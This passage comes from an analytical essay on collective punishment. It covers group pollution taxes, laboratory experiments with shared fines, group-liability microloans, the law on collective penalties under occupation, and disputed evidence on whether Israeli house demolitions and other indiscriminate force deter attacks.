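The general reason is simple. Let h be the harm that one factory does, R the harm that the others do, and T the target. When the total is above the target, each factory pays

h + R − T.

A factory cannot change T and takes R as given, so every extra dollar of harm it does adds a dollar to its own bill.

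The regulator could get the same effect without a target by charging each factory for all the harm in the river. But even after every factory had cut its pollution, each would pay 300, a total of 900 for 300 of harm, and some would close. With a target, the factories pay nothing for the harm that remains, so too many may open. Cooter and Porat suggest correcting this with a flat tax on each factory, 100 in this example.

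They say their rule is practical if the authorities can measure the total harm, can work out the best achievable level and have few enough polluters to deal with. A Florida law partly resembled it. To reduce phosphorus running off farms into the Everglades, the state set a tax on farmland that started at $24.89 an acre in 1996 and would rise in steps to $35. Farmers could avoid the increases if phosphorus in the whole area fell by more than 25%. But the law fixed the increases in advance, so a farmer's bill did not grow with each extra dollar of harm. Economists have tested taxes closer to Segerson's proposal in laboratory experiments.

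Miceli and Segerson point out that these schemes also address a different problem from that of a hidden culprit, where only one member of the group needs deterring. Every factory pollutes and can reduce its pollution, so if the factories are all alike, they will all meet the target or all miss it.

### How collusion and bankruptcy can defeat the scheme

Segerson's subsidy gives polluters a reason to collude. If harm falls a dollar below the target, each of the three factories receives a dollar, so together they would gain by spending up to three dollars to prevent one dollar of harm, which wastes money. This is why Cooter and Porat left the subsidy out.

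Without the subsidy, collusion does no damage if the target is right, because the factories gain nothing by going below it. But if the regulator mistakenly sets the target at 250 and each factory cuts its harm to 100, the total is 300 and each pays 50. None would cut further by itself, because that would cost more than it saved. Together, however, they would save 150 by cutting another 50, so they may spend far more on the cut than the 50 it is worth to society. Factories that have learned to coordinate their pollution may also start to fix prices.

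One factory can also try to exploit the others. It might refuse to cut its pollution, expecting them to cut more to avoid the charge. Or a rich factory might pollute more to ruin its competitors. If it exceeds the target by 20, it pays 20, but so does each rival, and a weak rival may have to close. Cooter and Porat think this will be rare, partly because factories that share a river often sell different products. The danger would be more serious among firms that compete directly.

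Bankruptcy is harder to deal with. Suppose one of the three factories can lose at most 10 before it goes bankrupt. Cutting its pollution would cost 25, so it keeps polluting. The other two have done everything the regulator wanted, but each must still pay 50. Cooter and Porat suggest that the regulator could raise the target when one polluter is certain to miss it. That would spare the careful factories, but nobody would then pay for most of the extra harm. It might also encourage companies to put their dirtiest work into subsidiaries with few assets.

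If the group provides a service, its members may meet the target by turning people away. In another of Cooter and Porat's examples, one hospital diagnoses skin cancer and a second treats it. Twenty percent of their patients die, compared with 15% under the best practice, and nobody can tell which hospital is at fault. If each must pay for all the excess deaths, both have a strong reason to improve, but also a reason to refuse the sickest patients.

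### Objections from both sides

Opponents of collective punishment object that the compromise still makes innocent people pay. Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, complained that a company could owe damages even when it had very probably played no part in the victim's injury. He also thought the right to clear oneself was worth little, because the companies were no more able than the victims to prove who had made the pills. This is a serious problem for old injuries, since a company can hardly produce records it had no reason to keep thirty years ago.

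Cooter and Porat answer the charge of collective punishment by noting that nobody pays if all the polluters meet the target. Even when somebody misses it, a careful factory usually pays less than it would under an ordinary rule that charged it for its own pollution. In the example, each careful factory pays 50 because of its bankrupt neighbour, but pays nothing for the 100 of harm it does itself. This is a good reply for polluters, because they all do some harm, but a firm whose work has never hurt anybody has no uncharged harm to offset what it pays.

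Supporters of deterrence have the opposite complaint, that each person pays too little when damages are shared. Dillbary and colleagues point out that an act unprofitable for one wrongdoer alone can become profitable once enough others join in and split the damages.

The problem is greatest when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose one of five equal firms can gain $500 million by skipping a precaution, but doing so creates a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the firm should take the precaution. But if each firm pays only a fifth of the damage, the culprit would pay $20 billion after a disaster. Its expected payment is then $200 million, so it gains by taking the risk.

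Overextraction would not help if each firm is worth only $20 billion, because the culprit cannot lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance could cover more of the damage, as shared insurance does for nuclear power stations. But it would restrain a firm only if the insurer could see that the firm had skipped the precaution and raise its premium. A regulator who could see the same thing could fine that firm without charging the other four.

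## Do groups under shared penalties behave better?

Researchers often use a public goods game to test whether people will restrain one another. Each player can keep his money or put some of it into a shared project that benefits the whole group. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping his money and still benefiting from what the others contribute. Holding back money stands in for an offence, and the experimenter can fine either the player who held back or his whole group.

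Chapkovski compared these two fines in an experiment with 108 Columbia University students, published in 2021. The students played 15 rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of three. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, together worth a dollar. For each token a player contributed, all three members received half a token, so the contributor lost half a token and the other two together gained one.

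In each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the group's contributions. Under individual fines, each player who had contributed 10 tokens or less then lost 7. Under collective fines, all three players lost 7 if even one of them had contributed 10 or less. In some groups, players could also punish one another at the end of each round, paying one token to take two from somebody else.

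If collective fines make members police one another, the groups with both collective fines and peer punishment should have contributed most. They didn't:

| Rules | Average contribution out of 20 | Players contributing 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fines | 8.20 | 47% |
| Collective fines | 8.06 | 51% |
| Individual fines and peer punishment | 11.35 | 31% |
| Collective fines and peer punishment | 10.03 | 36% |

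Without peer punishment, the type of fine made no real difference. Contributions started at 10 to 12 tokens and fell to 5 or 6 by the last round. With peer punishment, players contributed less under collective fines than under individual ones. This gap was statistically significant in Chapkovski's test, but the test seems to treat every decision as independent, even though the same three people reacted to one another for 15 rounds. Only 19 groups played with peer punishment. In a regression that allowed for differences between individuals, collective fines had no significant effect overall. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that collective fines helped, and only weak evidence that they did harm.

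Chapkovski calls collective fines ineffective, but he compared them only with individual fines, not with having no fines. His computer also always identified who had held back. An enforcer with that information could fine the culprit alone, which the prosecutors in Grand Rapids could not do.

The fines were also too small to deter a selfish player. Contributing nothing instead of 11 tokens saved him 5.5 tokens, while the expected fine was only 2.3. Under collective fines, holding back added even less to his expected fine, because someone else would often trigger the fine anyway. If each of the other two players had a 51% chance of holding back, his compliance would have prevented a fine in only 24% of checks, so holding back would have added about 0.6 tokens to his expected fine. Players who complied must have had some other motive, such as a wish to follow the rule. In 28% of all decisions,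 players contributed exactly 11 tokens, the least that avoided a fine.

### How innocent members react

Most of Chapkovski's students said afterwards that collective fines were unfair, and players who thought their rules were fairer contributed more. When peer punishment was available, men contributed more under collective fines than under individual ones (14.7 tokens versus 10.0), while women contributed less (8.1 versus 12.0). Women also tended to rate collective fines as less fair. But he did not set out to study sex differences, and these averages come from only 57 people.

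Players whom the computer caught holding back under collective fines tended to comply in the next round, perhaps because they felt guilty about costing their partners money. Chapkovski claims this improvement only for the short term. Those caught under individual fines contributed even less than before. Across all the treatments, however, players contributed about 1.3 tokens less after a check that led to a fine than after one that did not.

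An experiment in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (Milinski and Marotzke, 2022) suggests why. Nine students each started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the group raised less than €180, each student had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. In one version, the nine played as three teams, and any team could vote to fine another. A fine cost each member of the punishing team €0.50 and each member of the fined team €2.

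Teams imposed about nine fines per game, mostly on whichever team had contributed least, but total contributions were no higher than in games without fines. Usually one member of the fined team had paid nothing while the other two had each paid their fair share of €2. After the fine, those two averaged €1.97 a round, compared with €2.37 for similar players in games without fines. Their lower contributions offset any extra money the free-riders paid.

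People also respond to the enforcer's motives. In an unpublished experiment from 2007, the political scientist Eric Dickson gave one member of each group of five the power to punish the others collectively. According to Chapkovski, punishment raised contributions slightly and briefly when the enforcer profited from them. *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* reports that punishment provoked members into contributing more when the enforcer earned more from lower contributions. A group that sees the enforcer as an enemy may do the opposite of what he wants.

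### Why simulated groups do better

Computer simulations make collective punishment look much more effective. *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) simulated groups in which every member is penalized when some shirk, and the penalty grows with the number of shirkers. Cooperation spreads when cooperators do better than shirkers and declines when they do worse. If the penalty is large enough, a group in which everyone cooperates stays that way, because anyone who starts shirking loses more from the penalty than he saves by shirking. The penalty worked best in small groups and in groups where many members cooperated from the start.

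Milinski and Marotzke's students apparently resented paying for somebody else's offence. Simulated players do not, and a model that leaves out this resentment will overestimate what a fine can achieve. Chapkovski based his game on another simulation, by Chen, Sasaki and Perc, in which members punish only those who hold back contributions. His students could punish anyone, and other experiments have found that people sometimes punish generous players too.

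The rules also differed in ways unrelated to psychology. In Chapkovski's game, a player's expected fine was smaller than the gain from holding back, while the simulated groups reached full cooperation only when the penalty was large enough. Milinski and Marotzke tested a model in which a team could save itself by meeting its own target, so its members had good reason to discipline one another. But in their experiment, a team that did its share could still lose everything because of another team.

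People behave more like the simulations when the penalty is large and they have time to learn. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023), groups of four played 50 rounds. In each round a player contributed either all of his 20 tokens or none, and gained 10 by holding back. Players saw the total contribution, but their information about each individual was wrong 40% of the time, so they could rarely be sure who had held back.

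In one treatment, players voted before each round on whether everyone should lose 20 tokens if anyone didn't contribute, and the computer followed one randomly chosen vote. By the last ten rounds, these players contributed 66% of the time. Players contributed 30% of the time when a randomly chosen member decided on collective punishment after seeing the results. When players could punish individuals, they contributed 50% of the time if they had to commit to punishing beforehand and 29% if they decided afterwards. In groups where the collective rule was in force, 94% of players contributed in the last round.

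Groups that vote for such a rule may be more cooperative to begin with. The computer chose one member's vote at random to decide whether the group got the rule, so Duell and colleagues could compare groups with equal support for the rule, with and without it. The rule raised contributions significantly when two or three of the four members had voted for it, but made no clear difference when only one had.

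This fits the incentives under a shared penalty that can be imposed only once. A player who contributes avoids the loss of 20 only if the other three contribute too. Since he could gain 10 by holding back, he should contribute only if he thinks there is at least an even chance that all three will, which means each of them must have less than about a 21% chance of holding back. The vote may have helped by showing players that the others intended to cooperate. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing the rule from the effect of knowing the penalty in advance. A regulator can easily announce a penalty beforehand, but companies are less likely to vote for one.

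### When nobody can identify the cheats

Other recent experiments more closely resemble the problem of an unidentified culprit. In the "Mind Game", a player privately writes down a number, sees a random number on a screen and earns money if he says they match. Nobody can prove that a particular player lied, but the researchers know how often the numbers should match. If the chance of a match is 10% and 28% of players claim one, about a fifth of the players without a match must have lied.

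Schild and his colleagues found in *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* (2026) that collective punishment reduced dishonesty in this game by about 40% across four experiments. It worked on people with both more and less honest personalities, and the reduction was similar to what other studies have found for individual punishment. The four experiments were part of a project with 11,020 participants, about a hundred times as many as Chapkovski had. The results do not contradict his, because Schild and his colleagues compared collective punishment with no punishment, which is the more useful comparison for an enforcer who cannot identify the culprit.

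In another 2026 experiment, however, penalties on the whole group reduced cheating more than penalties on individuals did. Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group* reports that more than 700 people in Britain played a tax-reporting game, and suggests that concern for others may explain the result.

Part of a penalty's effect may come from the message it sends. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues had 1,556 people play a version of the Mind Game. Players threatened with a collective penalty if their group's dishonesty passed a certain level lied less, even though the penalty was too small to cancel out the gain from lying. Players told only that the group's dishonesty should stay below that level, with no penalty, lied even less. A small fine may therefore work less well than a simple request because it encourages people to calculate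 whether cheating pays.

A badly designed fine can make cheating worse. In 2021, researchers at an Israeli college asked 49 economics students to roll a die in private and promised them 10 shekels for each dot they reported. The average report was 4.18, although honest reports should average 3.5. The researchers then cancelled the payments and asked for a second roll, warning that they would fine every student who didn't report a one by the amount the group's average exceeded 3.5. The average rose to 5.02. In a second experiment with 57 students and no such threat, the average rose only from 4.21 to 4.35.

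With this fine, a student who added a dot to his report gained 10 shekels but raised his own fine by only about 0.2 shekels, because his lie raised the average by a forty-ninth of a dot. An honest student could expect to pay for everybody else's lies. *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* suggests that some students inflated their reports to make up for the fine they expected. If each student had instead had to pay for the group's whole excess, as in Cooter and Porat's scheme for polluters, an extra dot would have cost him as much as it earned. Every student also had the chance to offset the fine by cheating, an option that the innocent members of a suspect group may not have.

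These games with hidden cheaters test direct deterrence, concern for others and respect for rules. They cannot show whether people would police one another, because the players had no way to find or stop a cheater.

### Neighbours with real loans

Group lending is a better test of self-policing, because the borrowers are often neighbours and the money matters to them. Supporters of group liability, which makes members cover one another's debts, credit it for the high repayment rates of lenders such as the Grameen Bank. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) tested this claim with a bank in the Philippines. In one trial, the bank removed group liability from randomly chosen existing groups. In another, it randomly assigned new villages to loans with group or individual liability.

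Defaults did not increase in either trial. The existing groups that lost group liability were also larger after three years. In *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement*, an earlier paper on the first trial, Karlan and Giné concluded that banks can monitor borrowers and enforce loans as well as the borrowers' peers can.

The existing groups had formed under group liability, so their members might already have kept out people they distrusted. The trial in new villages avoids this problem. But in both trials, all the borrowers kept attending weekly meetings, where they may still have felt pressure to repay. The trials therefore show that a shared penalty added little to regular meetings, but neighbours may still influence one another.

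Group liability also had drawbacks. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, individual liability attracted more new clients and made existing lending centres 13.7 percentage points, or 37%, less likely to dissolve. Those figures imply that about 37% of centres dissolved under group liability, compared with 23% under individual liability. However, bank officers were less willing to open groups in new areas under individual liability, even though defaults had not risen.

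Foster, Postma and colleagues (2026), in *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment*, combined results from studies of groups that already had joint liability. They estimated a 94% probability that monitoring by fellow borrowers is associated with better repayment. Groups that punished defaulters had 89% higher odds of repaying, but the estimate was so uncertain that punishment may have no effect. Letting members choose one another seemed to make little difference. Most of the studies were not experiments, so groups that monitored their members may also have differed in other ways.

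In all these loans, the lender could see who had failed to pay. Neighbours might be more useful to an enforcer who could not identify the culprit, but the Philippine trials could not test this.

### What changes for large organisations

Experiments on pollution are closer to the situation companies face, because the regulator can measure only total pollution. In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpizar Rodriguez, Requate and Schram (2004) had managers of Costa Rican coffee mills and Costa Rican students play as polluters. Fining everyone worked about as well as fining one polluter at random, as Miceli and Segerson's model would predict. Most outcomes were efficient, though fewer than theory predicted. The managers behaved differently from the students, so results from students may not apply to businesses.

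In Camacho Cuena and Requate's *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* (2004), players cut pollution too little under both collective and random fines, and those with experience of the game cut it even less. Segerson's combined tax and subsidy worked better, although players then tended to cut slightly too much. The fines may have worked less well because a polluter who expects the others to trigger a fine anyway has little to gain from cleaning up, whereas under the tax and subsidy every unit he cuts lowers his tax or raises his subsidy.

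Small changes in the rules can matter a lot. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) tested 7,100 players, varying factors such as group size, the number of rounds and the cost of punishing another player. It concludes that researchers should ask when punishment works instead of whether it does. The study covered punishment between players, but the advice applies equally to collective fines.

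High stakes are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Chapkovski's fine was worth 35 cents, and experimenters rarely let participants lose their own money. A company that could lose its whole business because of a rival's mistake would have much more reason to watch that rival, and could afford to hire people to do it. Companies in the same industry also often know one another well, unlike anonymous participants in an experiment. But competitors keep secrets, and a rival's staff can hide a dangerous shortcut more easily than a villager can hide a missed loan payment.

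## Collective penalties in occupied territory: the law and the effects

Occupying armies can threaten to burn down people's houses, which no experimenter can do to participants, and they often face an unidentified culprit. For example, somebody cuts a telegraph wire or shoots a sentry at night, and the residents, whom the commander has power over, all say they saw nothing.

In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, German commanders fined French towns for sabotage. They also made local notables ride on trains so that anyone who attacked the railway would endanger them. After French irregulars blew up a railway bridge at Fontenoy in January 1871, German troops burned the village, and their commanders fined Lorraine ten million francs.

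Governments tried to limit collective penalties in the Hague Regulations of 1907, a set of rules for war on land. Article 50 forbids an occupier from imposing a general penalty, "pecuniary or otherwise", on a population for the acts of individuals, unless the population is "jointly and severally responsible" for them. An occupier could still punish villagers for a shooting by claiming that they shared responsibility because they had hidden the gunman or merely failed to report him.

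In the Second World War, German forces killed civilians in reprisal across occupied Europe. In September 1941, the high command issued an order describing the execution of 50 to 100 communists as a fitting response to the death of one German soldier. In Rome in March 1944, a partisan bomb killed 33 men from a police regiment, and the next day the Germans shot 335 men and boys in the Ardeatine Caves. Many of the victims had been in prison when the bomb went off, so the Germans knew they could not have planted it. The dead were largely people outside the suspect group, and the bombers were not among them.

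The law remained unclear even after the war. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted most of the German generals it tried for reprisal killings in the Balkans, but held that an army could lawfully shoot hostages as a last resort under strict conditions.

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 removed the exception in the Hague Regulations that had left room for collective penalties. Article 33 allows an occupier to punish a protected person, roughly a civilian in the hands of a foreign power, only for an offence that he personally committed. It bans collective penalties, intimidation, and reprisals against protected persons or their property. Article 34 bans taking hostages. Serralvo (2022), in *Concomitant Prohibitions*, notes that the governments at the Geneva conference accepted these rules even though they would place "serious restrictions" on an occupier's ability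 to protect itself.

### Why deterrence is no defence

Neither treaty defines collective punishment, and armies seldom admit to it. A commander who confines a village to its homes after a shooting can say that his soldiers need empty streets to search for the gunman. That may be true, or he may want to punish the villagers for the shooting.

The International Committee of the Red Cross published a new commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention in 2025, replacing one from 1958. It does not bind governments, but military lawyers and judges use such commentaries to interpret the treaty. According to Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026), the commentary makes a measure's purpose the "decisive criterion" for whether it is collective punishment. If someone shoots at soldiers from a village, a curfew that lasts as long as the search for the gunman may be lawful, but the same curfew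 is collective punishment if the commander imposes it to make the villagers suffer for the shooting.

An otherwise lawful measure can also be collective punishment. An occupier may have no duty to issue a certain kind of permit, but if it withdraws a whole village's permits because one resident attacked a soldier, it punishes the others for something they did not do. The commentary's other examples include suspending family visits to prisoners, restricting movement and demolishing homes. The harm does not have to be serious, so an occupier cannot defend a group penalty as mild, the way a teacher might defend keeping a class in after school.

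According to the commentary, a measure's purpose can be inferred from what officials said, the circumstances in which they acted, and whether the measure continued after the security need had passed. *Closing Loopholes Across Time* proposes a further test, under which a court should presume that the occupier meant to punish if a measure does far more harm than its stated security purpose could justify.

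Deterrence is one of the main reasons for punishing people, as in Becker's model, though many occupiers say they want to deter attacks, not to punish anyone. Serralvo notes that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia named deterrence as the first purpose of its sentences. The Red Cross also counts an occupier's purpose as punitive if it is to "harass, intimidate or exert pressure" on a group. That covers self-policing as well as direct deterrence, because threatening villagers until they hand over a gunman puts pressure on them.

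A legitimate purpose does not help an occupier that also aims to punish. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, for example, found that rebels who killed 63 civilians in the town of Kailahun meant both to terrorise the population and to punish supposed collaborators, and it treated the killings as both terrorism and collective punishment.

Serralvo compares the ban on collective penalties with the ban on torture, which applies even if torturing a prisoner would save lives. Economists weigh the harm of wrongful punishment against the crimes that a penalty prevents, but the Convention prohibits collective penalties no matter how many crimes they would prevent. An occupier may still take precautions against people it considers dangerous, including interning them, but it may not make some people suffer to influence others.

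### Israel's case for demolishing homes

Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip in 1967 and soon began demolishing the homes of Palestinians who had attacked Israelis. It relies on Regulation 119, an emergency rule the British made in 1945, when they governed Palestine. As written, the rule lets a commander destroy any house in a village or street if some of the inhabitants have committed a violent offence. In practice, the army destroys or seals the home in which the attacker lived. It stopped in 2005 and resumed in 2014.

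In *HaMoked* (2014), eight human rights organisations challenged the policy of demolishing attackers' homes before Israel's Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice. The government argued that it demolished homes only to deter, and that destroying the home of one particular attacker was not collective punishment. It also argued that explicit Israeli law prevailed over international law if the two conflicted.

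The army explained how the deterrent is meant to work in a case the following year, about a man it accused of organising the murder of an Israeli couple. It argued that a man planning an attack may hold back for his family's sake, and that relatives who know of his plan may stop him to save their home. It called the harm to the family "incidental" to this purpose. Rharade reproduces much of the judgment in *Israel/Occupied Palestinian Territory, House Demolition under Regulation 119*.

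Of the suspects whose homes the Israeli army destroyed during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, 47% were dead and 32% were in prison, so the people who lost a place to live were mostly their relatives. The threat would not deter attackers if they knew the army would give their families equally good houses. The policy therefore relies on the family's suffering to deter attackers, and the Kantian objection to using innocent people applies to it especially clearly.

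Three judges rejected the petition in 2014. Justice Elyakim Rubinstein wrote that the Hague Regulations require an occupier to keep order and, where possible, to respect the laws already in force, which included Regulation 119. He also thought the treaties came from an era before governments had to fight terrorist organisations that ignore them. He argued that judges should preserve the spirit of the treaties while letting Israel protect its residents.

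Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention was another obstacle, since it bans the destruction of property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Rubinstein accepted the argument that a campaign of terrorism can create such a need.

Rubinstein thought the main question was proportionality. A demolition could be lawful if demolitions in general deterred attacks and the harm to the residents was not excessive in comparison. The commander had to consider how serious the attack was, how strong the evidence was, how many people lived in the house, whether they were involved, and whether sealing one room would be enough. But he did not have to show that the residents had known about the attack. Rubinstein contrasted destroying a proven attacker's home with destroying a whole neighbourhood, which he called "inconceivable".

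The Israeli judges thus treat collective punishment as a matter of degree, but for the Red Cross it depends on purpose. The judges approve a demolition only if its purpose is to deter, and under the commentary that purpose makes it unlawful. The commentary also rejects the judges' reading of Article 53, limiting "military operations" to fighting and activities directly related to it and excluding destruction "as punishment or deterrent".

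Some Israeli judges have disagreed about Regulation 119. Justice Menachem Mazuz, dissenting in the 2015 case, wrote that the vast majority of Israeli and foreign authors thought it violated international law. He also thought the Court had never examined the question properly, because it kept relying on brief judgments from the 1980s and early 1990s.

The 2014 petitioners also complained that the army used the regulation only against Arabs, although Jews had committed comparable murders. The government replied that Jewish society did not need this deterrent. The judges held that the petitioners had not proved discrimination, but the government's reply shows how an enforcer can apply a group penalty to only one population and still justify it as deterrence.

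The requirement that demolitions deter has occasionally restrained the army. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court issues rare rejection of terrorist home demolition* reports that judges blocked one demolition because the army had waited about a year, too long for the demolition to deter anyone.

In the 2014 case, Justice Esther Hayut suggested that if relatives could show persuasively that they had tried to talk the attacker out of the attack, she would give this "very significant weight", enough in some cases to save the house. This would improve families' incentive to police themselves, because relatives who try to stop an attack and fail would otherwise lose their home just like relatives who encouraged it. But it does nothing for the most clearly innocent relatives, those who had no idea what the attacker was planning, because they have no such effort to prove.

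### Whether demolitions reduced suicide attacks

The Court's approach makes the legality of demolitions depend partly on whether they work. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, complains that for years the judges accepted, without asking for statistics, that demolitions worked. In the 2015 case, the judges saw a secret assessment with examples of attackers who had hesitated and relatives who had intervened because they feared for the family home. These examples support the idea that families, whose members often know one another's plans, police themselves, but they do not show how many other people the demolitions made more willing to attack.

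The army stopped demolitions in 2005 on the advice of a review committee under Major General Ehud Shani, but accounts differ on what it found about deterrence. The judges quoted the committee's presentation as finding a consensus among intelligence agencies that demolitions were linked to deterrence, but also as calling the practice "borderline legal". Just Security's *House Demolitions 2.0* reports that the committee concluded demolitions did not deter attackers and only increased hatred of Israel.

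Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, carried out the first systematic study of punitive demolitions. They collected records of all 628 between 2000 and 2005 and the home districts of 150 suicide attackers. Violent districts had many attackers and many demolitions, so a simple comparison between districts would make demolitions look counterproductive. The economists therefore tested whether a district produced fewer attackers in the month after the army had demolished more homes there than usual, allowing for differences between years.

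A one-standard-deviation rise in punitive demolitions, about two extra homes in a month, was associated with 11.7% fewer suicide attackers from an average district the following month. The effect faded over the next few months and did not extend to neighbouring districts.

This effect is small in absolute terms. The average district produced an attacker about once every seven months, so the estimate implies that the army would have to demolish about 115 homes there to prevent one. That would leave about 750 people homeless, at 6.5 residents per home. In Nablus, which produced more attackers than any other district, the army would have to demolish about 25 homes, leaving about 165 people homeless. Suicide attacks in the period killed three to four people each on average. Even if the estimate were right, a judge would have to weigh these figures, which leave out any effect on other kinds of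 violence and any lasting resentment.

Fallah (2024), in *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing*, argues that the first study is wrong. The dispute matters in law as well as economics because, he reports, the Court relied on an early draft of that study when it rejected the 2014 petition. JURIST's *The Israeli Supreme Court and House Demolitions in the West Bank* (2015) notes that one of the judges, Noam Sohlberg, spent much of his opinion summarising studies that found demolitions effective.

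Fallah's main objection is that a model controlling only for differences between years cannot separate the effect of the demolitions from that of the wider offensive in 2002. That spring, the Israeli army sent about 30,000 troops into Palestinian cities, where they killed or arrested militants, destroyed bomb workshops and gained the access they needed to demolish homes. Over the rest of the year, suicide attacks declined while demolitions rose from seven in June to 54 in December.

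He therefore accounted for differences between individual months and for how many Palestinians the army arrested in each district. He also counted curfews in the month before an attack instead of the same month. With these changes, the effect of punitive demolitions was no longer statistically significant. From May 2002, each extra arrest was associated with about 2% fewer attackers from the district the following month. Finding and detaining suspects therefore seems to have done more than punishing their families.

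Fallah describes the corrected effect of demolitions as zero, but his estimates are too imprecise to establish that. Most of the estimates in the 2023 working paper of the same title are still negative. When he counts by district and includes monthly controls and arrests, two extra demolitions are associated with about 4% fewer attackers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% fall to an 11% rise. The original estimate, an 11.7% fall, lies well within that range. The reanalysis shows that the data cannot support a confident claim of deterrence, but it does not rule out that demolitions deterred some attackers.

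Benmelech and his colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They excluded home demolitions that came soon after a suicide attack, when the army was most likely to be taking other measures too, and the effect barely changed. Fallah repeated this test with his additional controls and found no significant effect.

He also finds it odd that a deterrent would fade so quickly and stop at the district boundary. The army was demolishing attackers' homes throughout the occupied territories, so a man in a neighbouring district had the same reason to fear for his family. Benmelech and his colleagues suggest that people react most strongly to demolitions they have seen recently and nearby. That is possible, but one would also expect a local and temporary effect if the real cause was a military raid.

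### Curfews and clearing operations

Punitive demolitions are a poor test of whether punishing every suspect deters attacks, because the army first identifies an attacker. The family is punished for what a known member did, much as a Roman father was liable for his son's wrongs. If the army destroyed homes because it could not tell which villager had attacked, each household would be much less able to prevent the next attack.

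Curfews and precautionary demolitions come closer to punishing every plausible suspect, since they affect people whom the army has not linked to any attack. In a precautionary demolition, the army clears houses because of their location, such as near the Egyptian border or overlooking a road. The army says it does this to stop snipers and arms smugglers, not to punish the residents, though the residents may see little difference.

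Benmelech and colleagues found that curfews and precautionary house demolitions were both associated with more suicide attackers. The number of attackers was about 6% higher for each extra day of curfew, and 48.7% higher for a one-standard-deviation increase in precautionary demolitions, or about eight homes in a month. They concluded that violence is effective when it targets selected offenders but backfires when it is indiscriminate.

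Neither finding is strong. Both rest on comparisons of curfews and attacks in the same month. The army often imposed curfews in places that attackers came from, so the attacks may have caused the curfews. When Fallah used the previous month's curfews instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The data on precautionary demolitions cover less than two years and fewer than 30 suicide attackers. The result is significant only when the economists count attackers by district and leave out Rafah, a Gaza district on the Egyptian border. They excluded it as an outlier because more than half of the demolitions took place there. But only one suicide attacker came from Rafah in the whole uprising. If precautionary demolitions always produced more attackers, Rafah should have produced many, although attackers from Gaza also had more trouble reaching targets in Israel.

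### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

Research on other wars has also produced conflicting results. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), the political scientist Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages it did not shell. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others.

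Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas found nearly the reverse in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011). They compared which side controlled each hamlet before and after bombing. Where bombs fell on civilians, control shifted towards the communist Viet Cong insurgents. Benmelech and his colleagues also cite a study of Iraq in which violence rose after coalition forces killed civilians.

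The results from Chechnya and Vietnam may both be right, because the researchers measured different things. Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and his colleagues looked at who controlled each village. Insurgents have little reason to attack in a village they control, since few of their enemies are there. Attacks can therefore fall in a village while the insurgents grow stronger there, and an army that counted only attacks might wrongly think that its bombing had worked.

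Shelling can also reduce attacks without deterring anyone, by killing fighters, destroying their supplies or driving away the people who feed and shelter them. A fine or a curfew does none of these things, so an enforcer cannot assume that a milder group penalty would reduce attacks to a lesser degree.

Lyall's comparison is persuasive largely because Russian gunners often fired more or less at random. If they had chosen their targets, the shelled villages might have differed from the rest in ways that also affected the number of attacks. But if the shelling was random, a village could not avoid it by keeping the insurgents out, and helping them added almost nothing to its risk of being shelled. Villagers may have believed otherwise and begged the fighters to leave, but the fall in attacks is weak evidence for deterrence in the economists' sense.

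The strength of the insurgents probably mattered too. People who are angry at an army, or frightened of it, can join the other side only if it can take them in. The Viet Cong were organised in much of the countryside and could recruit such people and offer them some protection. Chechen insurgents were fighting a much larger army that had already taken the main towns, so supporters had less to gain by joining them.

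An occupier who wants residents to name a hidden gunman has to make talking safer than silence. Bombing their village does not do that, because a villager who expects the bombs to fall whatever he does gains nothing by informing. If the insurgents kill informers, he also has a strong reason to keep quiet.

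## Trade sanctions on whole industries and countries

Governments often punish foreigners through trade because they cannot arrest them. The narrowest trade sanctions bar dealings with named firms. Broader ones cover an industry or a region, such as those on all cotton from Xinjiang in western China, and the broadest cover a whole country. Widening a sanction harms more people who did nothing wrong, but it also makes the sanction harder to evade.

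A firm named in sanctions can conceal its trade by using other companies. In July 2026 a ton of cotton shirts arrived in Los Angeles from southern Vietnam. Reuters' *How firms linked to sanctioned Chinese cotton giant sell clothes* (2026) used shipment records to trace them to a manufacturer closely related to Esquel, a Chinese textile group. The origin of the goods can also be obscured, because a mill can mix Xinjiang cotton with cotton from elsewhere, and a factory in a third country can sew the cloth into shirts under its own label.

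Proving each case is also expensive. Suppose a government spends $500,000 collecting enough evidence to list a firm, and the owners then spend $20,000 setting up a new company under another name. The government can't keep up, however good its evidence is. If it bars the whole region instead, the owners have to move the factory to avoid the ban.

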